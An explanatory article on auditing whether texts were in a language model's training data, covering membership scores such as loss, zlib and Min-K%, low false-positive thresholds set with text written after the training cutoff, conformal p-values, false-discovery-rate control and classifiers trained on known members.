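# Using text written after a model's training cutoff as known non-members in training-data audits

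## What a training-data audit measures and why it needs unseen text

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, the training data, by adjusting its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. Many leading developers no longer disclose what their training data contains. A training-data audit tries to find out from the finished model whether a particular article, book or set of test questions was in that data.

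A text is a member if it was in the model's training data and a non-member otherwise. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a disputed text, called the candidate text, is a member.

Rights holders have the most obvious reason to ask whether a model was trained on their text. In July 2026, Katz reported in *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI* that three publishers and the author Scott Turow had sued Google, alleging that it used copyrighted books to train its Gemini models. In an older case that writers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, the parties finished their written arguments on summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) in November 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

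People who test models also ask whether particular text was in the training data. If a benchmark's questions were, a high score may only show recall, a problem that evaluators call contamination. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that OpenAI dropped this coding benchmark, which it had released in 2024, because its analysis found flawed tests and leakage into training data.

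Other auditors are concerned with privacy. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of medical data, where learning that someone's record was in a study can amount to learning their diagnosis. An auditor inside the company can look up which records went into training, and runs the test to learn what an outsider could work out. Rights holders and most evaluators are outsiders, so they can't look up the records. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, found that early research on language models focused mostly on privacy, and that copyright and contamination became prominent later.

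### Three membership scores

Membership inference starts from a membership score, a number computed from the model's behaviour on a text and oriented here so that higher means more likely a member. The plainest one goes back to Yeom and colleagues and uses the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a text x of N tokens, where the model gives each token a probability p based on the tokens before it, the average loss is

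L(x) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Training lowers L(x) for texts in the training data, so a low loss suggests membership. The loss score is −L(x). Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L(x) and ranks texts in the same order as the loss.

The trouble is that some text is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) ran into this straight away. Its authors generated 200,000 passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and looked for memorised text among those with the lowest perplexity. Most of the false alarms were strings that repeat the same phrase over and over. Their remedy was to divide by Z(x), the number of bits the text takes up after compression with zlib, an ordinary file compressor:

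zlib score = −L(x) / Z(x)

A repetitive string compresses to a small size, so its small Z offsets its small L. However, L is an average per token while Z is a total for the whole text, so a longer text tends to get a score nearer zero, and hence more member-like, whether or not the model trained on it. The GPT-2 passages were all 256 tokens long, but an auditor with texts of mixed lengths should cut them to the same length before scoring them.

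Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, took another route. Their hypothesis is that a text from outside the training data usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, and that a member contains fewer of them. So they ignore the easy tokens altogether. Their score, Min-K%, takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, E tokens in all, and averages their log-probabilities:

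Min-K% score = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over those E tokens only

They tried values of k from 10 to 50 and settled on 20.

This example uses made-up probabilities and, for simplicity, treats each word as a single token in the invented sentence "The mayor of Ostrava bought a tuba on Tuesday."

| Token | Probability | Natural log |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| mayor | 0.01 | −4.61 |
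| of | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Ostrava | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| bought | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| a | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| tuba | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| on | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Tuesday | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| . | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The ten log probabilities add up to −30.16, so the loss is 3.02 and the loss score is −3.02. With k at 20, Min-K% keeps two of the ten tokens, "tuba" and "Ostrava", and averages −6.91 and −6.21 to get −6.56. Suppose training on the sentence had raised the probability of "Ostrava" to 0.02 and "tuba" to 0.01 and changed nothing else. The loss score would rise by less than half a point, to −2.56, while Min-K% would rise by almost two, to −4.61. The example is contrived, since the whole change falls on the rare words, but this is the pattern Shi and colleagues expect.

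*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) still uses the loss, zlib and Min-K%++ (a refinement of Min-K%) scores as baselines.

### Thresholds and error rates

The auditor picks a threshold and labels every text that scores above it a member. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test labels as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a score that perfectly separates members from non-members gives 1.0.

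Most papers report AUC as their main result, but it can be badly misleading for an audit. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, using an image classifier and the loss score. On a balanced set of members and non-members, the score classified 60% of images correctly. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members, only 48% were members. With the threshold set for an FPR of 0.1%, the test found no members. It could confidently identify only non-members, which does not help a plaintiff show that a work was used in training. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed, low FPR.

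Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 books, of which 100 were in the training data. A test with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% flags 60 members and 90 non-members, so most of the books it flags were not in the training data. A test with a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1% flags 20 members and 9 non-members. The second test misses far more members, but its flags are much stronger evidence that a book was in the training data.

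### What the auditor can query

All three scores require the probability of every token in a text that the auditor supplies. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model whose weights are free to download, but many commercial services return only generated text, which is not enough to calculate the scores. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only generated text. The auditor gives the model the opening of the candidate text, samples many continuations, and measures how much of the real remainder they reproduce in matching runs of words. Heavy overlap is treated as a sign of membership. The method tends to improve with more samples.

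At the other extreme, an auditor may have the model's weights and its gradients, which describe how the loss would change with each parameter. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), a study of classifiers, cites earlier findings that attacks using only a model's outputs do nearly as well as attacks using its internals, because the loss is the strongest single predictor of membership.

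Papers label these levels of access inconsistently. In the review by Meeus and colleagues, "black-box" means access to token probabilities and "no-box" means access to generated text alone, whereas Hallinan and colleagues use "black-box" for generated text alone and classify the loss score as "white-box". Stating what the auditor can obtain is safer than relying on these labels.

### Why unseen text is scarce

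Whether a score of −6.56 is high depends on the same model's scores for similar sentences that were not in its training data. An auditor also needs texts known to be non-members to estimate the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-members wrongly flagged as members.

The formal definition of membership inference assumes that members and non-members come from the same distribution. Carlini and colleagues, adapting Yeom and colleagues, define it as a game. A challenger draws a training set from some distribution of data, trains a model on it, and flips a coin to decide whether to give the adversary a random member or a fresh example. The adversary has to say which it received. Both kinds of example come from the same distribution, so the example alone doesn't reveal the answer. Yeom and colleagues prove for their version of the game that the adversary can beat chance only through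 access to the model. A real audit has no challenger to supply the fresh examples.

Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, observe that most large models have trained on the same few public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl and the free books of Project Gutenberg, so an auditor can name probable members without the developer's help. Wikipedia articles are also very likely members. Non-members are much harder to find. Meta reportedly trained its first LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens and LLaMA 3 on 15 trillion. At that scale, almost any public text from before the model's release might have been included, and an outsider cannot rule it out for a 2009 novel or a 2015 forum post. Some open models come with a held-out set, texts of the same kind that the developer kept out of training, but these are not the models at issue in lawsuits.

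In principle, an auditor could do without known non-members by training reference models. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues trains many such models on random subsets of similar data, only some of which include the candidate text. It fits one bell curve to the candidate's loss under the models that trained on it and another to its loss under the rest. It then compares how well each curve explains the candidate's loss under the model being audited. Because both curves describe the same text, the comparison controls for the text's difficulty.

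Auditors cannot realistically train reference models for a commercial language model because, as Shi and colleagues note, they usually do not know the distribution of its training data, and training even one comparable model would cost far too much. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 of them for each attack. The largest had about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For models that had gone through their training data once, a common choice in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Repetition made the attack considerably more accurate, and one small model's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the team halved its training set and ran through it twice. These results came from close to the best method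 available, with a budget and a knowledge of the training data that no outside auditor has.

### Text from after the cutoff

A much easier way to get known non-members is to select text by date. Developers stop collecting text at some point, and the date they state for this is the training cutoff. A model cannot have trained on an article that nobody had yet written. Post-cutoff text, meaning text written after that date and used as known non-members, therefore seems to provide as many labeled examples as an auditor needs, with almost no effort. The auditor would then need only a modest set of known members to go with it.

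Two groups independently arrived at the idea of using later text as known non-members in 2023. Meeus, Jain and colleagues, whose paper first circulated that October, took books and academic papers from sources used to train OpenLLaMA, an open model, and paired them with later additions to the same sources. They used these pairs to train a classifier that judges whole documents. The same month, Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiMIA, in which "MIA" stands for "membership inference attack", the usual term in the privacy literature.

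WikiMIA consists of Wikipedia pages about events. For the non-members, Shi and colleagues set a cutoff of January 1, 2023 and used Wikipedia's API to collect event pages created after that date. An account of something that happened in 2023 can't copy an earlier version, whereas a new page about a medieval castle could repeat sentences that have been online for years. For the members, they took pages from before 2017, reasoning that models such as LLaMA, GPT-NeoX and OPT all came out later and all had Wikipedia in their training data. (At one point the paper puts the boundary at 2016.) They removed pages with little prose, such as those with titles beginning "List of" or "Timeline of". That left 394 recent events, and they drew 394 old ones at random to match.

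They then cut the texts to lengths of 32, 64, 128 and 256, because short passages are harder to classify and mixing lengths can change which method looks best. A second version uses ChatGPT paraphrases of every passage to test whether a score still works when the wording is no longer exact. The benchmark leaves out pages from between 2017 and 2022, because whether they were in the training data would depend on the model. The same dataset can therefore be used for any model that was trained on Wikipedia and whose training data ends before 2023. The pipeline is automatic, so the date is easy to move forward. Hallinan and colleagues use an updated version, WikiMIA-24, whose non-members all date from after March 1, 2024.

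Across five models, Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA, and the plain loss averaged 0.67. Detection was easier with larger models and longer passages, as one would expect if the scores reflected memorised text. However, the language of WikiMIA's two halves also differs enough to separate them without querying a model.

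## Setting the decision threshold with text written after the cutoff

Comparing membership scores on WikiMIA requires both members and non-members. An auditor with a single candidate text needs only non-members, such as post-cutoff text, to set a decision threshold. For a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of non-members exceed.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong without such a comparison. An earlier method counts a sentence as memorised if a search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. With Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, the search succeeds on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training cutoff.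 Llama 2 can't have memorised Brunson's remark, so a successful search doesn't show that it memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

### The procedure

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. Their score is the probability that the model generates a text, but the same steps work with any membership score:

1. Choose the model, the score, its settings and the target FPR before looking at any results.
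2. Collect post-cutoff text from the candidate's own source. For a newspaper article, that means later articles from the same paper, and preferably the same section.
3. Match the format and length. If the candidate is the first 256 tokens of an article without its headline, every comparison text should be too.
4. Score all the comparison texts in the same way.
5. Sort the scores. With n texts and a target FPR of α, multiply α by n + 1 and round down to get K. The threshold is the Kth-highest score.
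6. Score the candidate, and flag it as a member only if it scores strictly above the threshold.

Anything that raises the scores of seen and unseen text alike also raises the threshold. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which they ask a chat model to repeat a passage that is already in the prompt. The model copies members and non-members equally well, so the test can't show whether a passage was in the training data.

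In a more realistic experiment, they gave Wikipedia passages to OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, and checked whether it reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of members and 1.84% of matched non-members. Without the non-member rate, an auditor would have counted every success as memorisation, although the model succeeds about a quarter as often on text it never saw.

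### What known members add

None of these steps uses a known member, but other ways of choosing a threshold do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, pick the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on a validation set, which has to contain both members and non-members. Accuracy also weights false accusations and missed members equally, so the resulting FPR could be far higher than a court would tolerate.

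Post-cutoff text can't provide the true positive rate (TPR). A candidate that falls below the threshold might be a non-member or a member that left little trace in the model, so Cooper and colleagues draw no conclusion from a negative result.

An auditor who also has known members can estimate the TPR and work out how much a negative result lowers the chance of membership. Suppose 10 of 50 known members clear a threshold set for an FPR of 1%. The estimated TPR is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%. Members would then fail the test 80% of the time and non-members 99% of the time, so failing is very weak evidence against membership. It would lower a 50% chance of membership only to about 45%. If 48 of the 50 had cleared the threshold, failing would lower the same 50% chance to about 4%.

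The known members should resemble the candidate, but the texts that an outsider can confidently call members tend to be Wikipedia pages and classic books, which may appear many times in the training data. A TPR estimated from them will probably be too high for an obscure blog post that appeared only once.

### The p-value and the condition behind it

A threshold gives a yes or no. The auditor can also report how unusual the candidate's score is, using a rank-based p-value:

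p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

The candidate's p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of post-cutoff texts and r is the number of them that score at least as high as the candidate. If 3 of 1,000 texts score that high, p is 4/1001, or about 0.4%. The added 1 counts the candidate itself. Without it, a candidate that outscored every comparison text would get a p-value of zero, which no finite sample can justify.

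The formula is valid provided that the candidate, if unseen, is exchangeable with the comparison texts. Scores are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. An unseen candidate's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The chance that it lands among the top K is K/(n + 1), so the chance of a p-value at or below α is at most α. Ties can only make the test more conservative. This result holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or how the model works.

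An auditor can break the condition by choosing a candidate because the model already seemed to know it, or by dropping comparison texts whose scores look odd. The condition also fails if older unseen text scores differently from newer text. Even when it holds, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an error rate measured across other texts is the wrong quantity for a claim about the candidate.

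### An example with 1,000 articles

Suppose a newspaper wants to test one old article at an FPR of 1%, and its auditor collects 1,000 articles written after the cutoff. One percent of 1,001 is 10.01, so K is 10 and the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The old article must score above this threshold, so at most nine of the later articles can score as high as it does. The smallest p-value the auditor could report is 1/1001, or just under 0.1%.

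The 1% figure is an average over all the sets of 1,000 articles that the auditor might have collected. This particular set may contain slightly more or fewer high scorers than usual, which shifts the threshold and its true FPR. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use an earlier result that gives the exact distribution of the true FPR. If the articles are independent draws from the same population as an unseen candidate, and no scores tie, that distribution is Beta(K, n + 1 − K), which here is Beta(10, 991). Its mean is 10/1001, and 95% of it lies between about 0.48% and 1.70%. If the newspaper used the threshold on 10,000 unseen articles, it might wrongly flag anywhere from about 50 to about 170 of them.

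The chance that the true FPR is above 1% is about 46%. An auditor who wants more assurance can set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which lowers the chance to about 3%. The auditor will then miss some members that would have cleared the tenth-highest score.

The same calculation for other numbers of texts shows how much a small collection costs:

| Post-cutoff texts | Target FPR | Threshold | Smallest p-value | 95% range of true FPR |
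|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5th-highest score | 1/101 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 100 | 1% | highest score | 1/101 | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10th-highest score | 1/1001 | 0.48% to 1.70% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | highest score | 1/1001 | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100th-highest score | 1/10,001 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 100 texts written after the cutoff, a test with a target false positive rate of 1% is only just possible. The threshold depends entirely on the highest score, and the true rate could easily be three times the target. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 texts. A newspaper can probably find that many without much trouble, but a novelist who has published two books since the cutoff will struggle.

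### Testing many candidates

Rights holders usually have more than one text to test, so false flags add up, as they did for the publisher with 1,000 books. Even a very low FPR may be too high when few candidates are members. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, imagine one million candidates, of which 1,000 are members. With an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 80%, more than half of the flagged texts would be non-members.

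The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flagged texts that are non-members. According to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, claims about individual documents need both the TPR at a low FPR and the share of flagged texts that are members, calculated for a stated proportion of members among the candidates. This share is closely related to the FDR.

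An older remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates to limit the chance of even one false flag. It is too strict for most audits. With 1,000 comparison texts and an overall limit of 5%, an audit that uses it can't flag anything once there are more than 50 candidates, because no p-value can be small enough to meet the threshold.

The usual way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor uses the same pool of non-members to compute a p-value for each of m candidates, then sorts the candidates from smallest p-value to largest. For a target FDR of q, the auditor finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no greater than kq/m, and flags the first k candidates. Suppose there are 200 candidates, the target is 10% and the twelfth-smallest p-value is 0.005. The limit for k = 12 is 12 × 0.1/200, or 0.006, so the twelfth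 p-value is below its limit. If no larger k meets its limit, the auditor flags 12 texts. At most about one of the 200 candidates would be expected to get a p-value of 0.005 or lower by chance, which is less than 10% of the 12 flagged.

The size of the pool also matters. With 10,000 candidates, 1,000 comparison texts and the same 10% target, the procedure flags at least 100 texts or none. It would therefore not report an article that the model had plainly memorised unless it also flagged at least 99 others.

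Using one pool for every candidate also makes the p-values dependent on each other. If the pool's non-members happen to score low, every candidate looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues show that, because of this dependence, Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, can give a false alarm 20.5% of the time at a nominal 5% when there are three times as many candidates as non-members in the pool. They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence. The guarantee is again an average over possible pools, so an auditor with an unlucky pool may do worse.

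*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) builds the procedure into a wrapper for existing membership inference methods. Its non-members come from an auxiliary dataset that the auditor holds and that follows the same distribution as the training data, rather than from post-cutoff text. In the main version, the auditor trains surrogate models on part of this dataset, then trains a classifier to tell the surrogates' members from their non-members. The auditor ranks each candidate's score under the target model against scores from a separate part of the dataset, which the surrogates did not train on, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment.

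The experiments use image classifiers. The FDR mostly stayed below its target, and detection was about as good as before. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, accuracy went from 76.8% to 78.2% and AUC barely changed. In a version based on LiRA with half the candidates non-members, the FDR was 14.5% against a target of 15%. The theorem from Zhao and colleagues gives a limit of 7.5% in this case, because it multiplies the target by the proportion of non-members, yet they present the result as close agreement with their guarantee. The gap may arise because the comparison scores come from surrogates while the candidates' scores come from the target model, and the two may not be fully exchangeable. For a large language model, training surrogates would be too expensive for the method to be used anyway.

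Liu and colleagues' method needs no surrogates, and they name text from after the training cutoff as a suitable source of non-members. Benjamini–Hochberg misses some members because it allows for the possibility that every candidate is a non-member. Liu and colleagues try to recover some of these detections by estimating the proportion of non-members. Non-members' p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while members' p-values rarely fall near 1, so the proportion can be estimated from the density near 1. The method multiplies each p-value by this estimate before running Benjamini–Hochberg. If half the candidates appear to be members, the p-values halve. This version's guarantee holds only in the limit of many candidates.

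Known members allow a second estimate of the proportion of candidates that are members. If known members average a score of −2.0, known non-members −3.0 and the candidates −2.8, then about 20% of the candidates are members.

On WikiMIA with Pythia-1.4B, the method had an FDR of 4.94% against a target of 5%, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method. But Liu and colleagues drew the comparison pool and the unseen candidates at random from the same later pages, so exchangeability held by construction. The method also finds few members when the target is low. With a target of 10%, it found between 0.5% and 5.9% of them across three models and three scores. The most impressive result, a rise from 52% to 86% of members found, used a target of 50%, which allows half of the texts identified as members to be non-members.

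Pooling evidence across a long document may help. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, split each document into passages, combine several membership scores for each passage, and merge the results into one document score before computing p-values and applying Benjamini–Hochberg. They weight the scores using a small set of documents whose membership status is known. In one case study, they treat 105 books from 2021 or earlier as members and 60 books from 2023 as non-members. Each book contributes about 34 passages but counts as only one comparison text, so even if all 60 later books went into the comparison pool, no candidate could get a p-value below 1/61, or about 1.6%.

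## Training a classifier from a small set of known members

Min-K% uses only the least likely fifth of a text's tokens, because its inventors expected signs of membership to appear there. An auditor with labelled examples can instead compute many numbers from the model's behaviour on each text and train a classifier to learn which of them separate members from non-members.

The simplest classifier of this kind is logistic regression. It multiplies each number f (a "feature") by a weight w, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

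P(member) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … ))

Training sets the weights and the constant b so that the classifier's output is near 1 for known members and near 0 for known non-members. Post-cutoff text supplies the non-members, so the auditor only needs to find some known members.

The classifier's output is a membership score, so the auditor can set a threshold for it by ranking, as with any other score. The comparison texts must be ones the classifier did not train on, because a classifier tends to give its own training non-members unusually low scores, which would put the threshold too low and produce too many false flags. If a newspaper with 1,000 later articles uses 500 for training and keeps 500 for the threshold, the smallest p-value it can report rises from 1/1001 to 1/501.

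### Where known members come from

Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg are obvious sources of known members. Meeus and colleagues took theirs from PG-19, a set of 28,752 English books from Project Gutenberg, all published before 1919.

Known members can also come from the model's own output. *Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers prompted several models, including Pythia and LLaMA-7B, with common five-token openings, then searched terabytes of web text for the 50-token continuations. More than 1% of the continuations were memorised training text. An exact match of that length is strong evidence of membership, unless the passage is standard wording such as a licence notice. But this method finds only the text that the model memorised best. A classifier trained on such passages may recognise extreme memorisation and miss an ordinary article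 that appeared once in the training data.

Known members should therefore come from the same kind of source as the candidate. Xin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, tested this on text encoders such as BERT, which turn a text into a list of numbers for other software to use. Their known members came from Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, a collection of mostly unpublished fiction. When they trained the classifier on members from one collection and tested it on the other, recall (another name for the TPR) fell noticeably but stayed above 0.7.

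Xin and colleagues also found that 1,000 known members were enough for accuracy, precision and recall above 0.7, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are members. But their non-members came from other datasets, including film reviews, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell reviews from encyclopedia articles. In a stricter test, they replaced the test non-members with GPT-3.5 paraphrases of the members. For BERT, accuracy then ranged from 0.56 to 0.83, depending on the task they had fine-tuned the encoder for.

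### What wrong labels do

An outsider can rarely be certain that a text is a member. Developers filter their sources, remove duplicates and sometimes keep only a sample, so a particular Wikipedia page or Victorian novel may not have been in the training data.

Suppose that a share a of the supposed members are really non-members and a share b of the supposed non-members are really members. If the errors are random, so that the mislabelled texts are otherwise typical, the AUC that the auditor measures is

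measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

If a test's true AUC is 0.80 and 20% of the texts labelled as members are actually non-members, the auditor would measure an AUC of 0.74. A true TPR of 20% at an FPR of 1% would be measured as 16.2%. Random errors in the member set therefore make a test look worse than it is, which is safer for an audit than making it look better.

Mislabelled members also make the classifier harder to train. If 20% of the members are mislabelled, the average difference between the two sets shrinks by a fifth, and estimating it with the same relative precision takes about 1.6 times as many examples.

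Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the developer dropped every short Wikipedia page before training and the auditor doesn't know, all the short pages in the auditor's member set are mislabelled, and the classifier may learn to flag short pages the model never saw. Testing on more pages labelled the same way wouldn't reveal the problem, because their labels contain the same mistake.

Meeus and colleagues avoided wrong labels by checking their labels against the public training data of OpenLLaMA, the model they audited. They did not establish how well their classifier would perform without that check.

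### How few examples are enough

Wang and colleagues give the most detailed answer in this early work. They tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection of about 800 gigabytes. Their features come from the model's gradients. Training pushes the parameters towards a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss on the training data, so gradients might be smaller for members. Wang and colleagues call this only a loose motivation, since training minimises the average loss, not the loss on each text.

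A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, which is far too many for a small classifier. Wang and colleagues therefore reduce the gradient g of each layer to three norms, which are different ways to measure its size:

- ‖g‖₁ = |g₁| + |g₂| + …
- ‖g‖₂ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)
- ‖g‖∞ = the largest |gᵢ|

A gradient of (3, −4, 0) has an L1 norm of 7, an L2 norm of 5 and a maximum norm of 4. The features also include the same three norms for the gradient with respect to the input embedding, the numerical form in which the text enters the model. This gives about 450 features for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and 1,170 for the largest, with 6.9 billion.

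They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, each 2,048 tokens long, and tested them on 2,000 others of each kind. These are the results for Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters:

| Method | AUC | TPR at 0.5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.53 | 0.25% | 0.55% |
| Min-K% | 0.54 | 0.25% | 0.60% |
| Largest entry of the input gradient | 0.67 | 0% | 0.05% |
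| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 5.5% | 12.6% |
| Neural network | 0.78 | 22.0% | 24.3% |

An auditor who chose between the two classifiers by AUC alone would pick the wrong one. Their AUCs are almost the same, but at an FPR of 0.5% the neural network identifies four times as many members as the other classifier. The single gradient norm has a respectable AUC but is useless at a low FPR.

Results varied a lot between models. On Pythia-2.8B, the AUC was only 0.56 for logistic regression and 0.54 for the neural network, although both did well on the next smaller and the next larger model. An auditor can't assume that accuracy on one model carries over to another, so they have to set aside some labelled texts to test the classifier on the model being audited.

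Wang and colleagues then repeated the Pythia-1B experiment with fewer examples. The row for 10,000 repeats the main result, so the sizes appear to count members and non-members separately. The margins are 95% intervals.

| Examples of each kind | Logistic regression AUC | Neural network AUC | Neural network TPR at 0.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0% |
| 500 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.6% |
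| 1,000 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 5.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 12.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.01 | 22.0% |
| 15,000 | 0.78 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 19.5% |

They conclude that around 1,000 examples, or about 1/100,000 of the model's training text, are enough. That seems fair for AUC, but it is too optimistic for an audit that needs a low FPR, because the neural network's TPR nearly quadrupled between 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

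The results for 100 examples are even less informative about low error rates. All the TPRs at that size are whole percentages, which suggests that the test set had also shrunk to 100 members. If it also had only 100 non-members, an FPR of 0.5% would mean misclassifying half a text, which is impossible. Logistic regression still learned something from so few examples, but the neural network, which has far more weights to fit, did little better than chance.

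All of this requires the model's weights. Wang and colleagues simulated a weaker version for services that reveal token probabilities but not weights. This version uses a known technique to reconstruct the model's final layer from its outputs, up to an unknown transformation, and computes the gradient for that layer alone. On Pythia-1B, logistic regression with these features had an AUC of 0.69 but a TPR of only 1.2% at an FPR of 0.5%.

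### A random split is not a date split

Wang and colleagues write that non-members "could be constructed e.g., based on knowledge of an LLM's release date", but they did not test this. They took their non-members from the Pile's validation set, a random portion of the same collection that the developers had kept out of training, so members and non-members did not differ systematically in date.

This makes the experiment good evidence that gradients carry a trace of membership, and that a classifier can find it with about 1,000 examples. But the experiment doesn't show what a classifier learns when all the non-members are later than all the members. The classifier is trained to use any difference that separates the two sets, and new names, events and phrases may be much easier to detect than faint memorisation. An old article that the model never saw could then get a high score because it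 is old. A fixed score such as the loss may also vary with date, but nobody has tuned it to do so. Extra features and examples could make the problem worse by helping the classifier recognise dates.

Wang and colleagues found that Min-K% reached an AUC of at most 0.55 on Pythia-1.4B with the random split. They suspected that its better results on WikiMIA came from the difference in date between that benchmark's two halves.

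The choice of non-members made a large difference in another of their experiments. They took the openings of training passages, had Pythia-1.4B write 20 alternative endings for each, and checked how often a classifier ranked the true ending first. The classifiers trained with validation text as non-members did so 15% of the time with logistic regression and 22% with the neural network. Retraining them with generated endings as non-members, while keeping the same language model and type of features, raised these figures to 90% and 88%.

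Labelled examples may also help less on other models, even with a random split. On OLMo-DETECT, they add little once the two sets are matched.

### Classifying whole books and papers

Meeus and colleagues did train on later documents. Their classifier needs token probabilities but no gradients, and it judges a whole document at once:

1. Run the model over the document in stretches of, say, 128 tokens. For each token, record the probability p that the model gave it and the probability p_max of the model's top guess.
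2. Correct for rarity. If the token makes up a share f of all tokens in the labelled documents, compute v = (1 − (p_max − p)) / f and take −log v.
3. Sort these values into 1,000 bins and record what share of the document's tokens falls into each.
4. Give the 1,000 shares to a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees (here 500).

The team tried several versions of each step, and this one worked best. For academic papers, the training data ended in February 2023, so the members dated from that month or earlier and the non-members from March 2023 onwards. The non-member books were ones that Project Gutenberg had added after February 2019, but the books themselves were old, so they were not strictly post-cutoff text. To limit differences in language between member and non-member books, the team kept only those first published between 1850 and 1910.

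They sampled 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members of each type, all at least 5,000 tokens long. They trained on 1,600 documents, tested on the other 400, and rotated until every document had been in a test set.

| Documents | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.856 | 18.8% | 64.4% |
| Papers | 0.678 | 5.9% | 19.5% |

Scores designed for short passages, including the loss and Min-K%, did not exceed an AUC of 0.57 on the same documents, even when averaged over many passages. The classifier's AUC rose from 0.62 with a random 100-token excerpt from each book to 0.83 with 25,000 tokens.

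A large archive can supply enough non-members quickly. The archive of papers grew by more than 10,000 a month, so 1,000 papers written after the cutoff were available within days. Project Gutenberg added only a handful of books a day, so an auditor would have to wait months for as many books.

It is less clear how much of the result reflects membership. The correction for rarity puts each token's frequency into the features, and frequency depends only on the text. Suppose the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.02 and its top guess 0.30, so the numerator of v is 0.72. Then −log v is −8.88 if the token makes up one in 10,000 tokens and −2.67 if it makes up one in 20. If training on the document had made the rarer token the model's top guess, the numerator would be 1 and −log v would be −9.21. In this example, membership changes the value by 0.33, compared with 6.21 for rarity.

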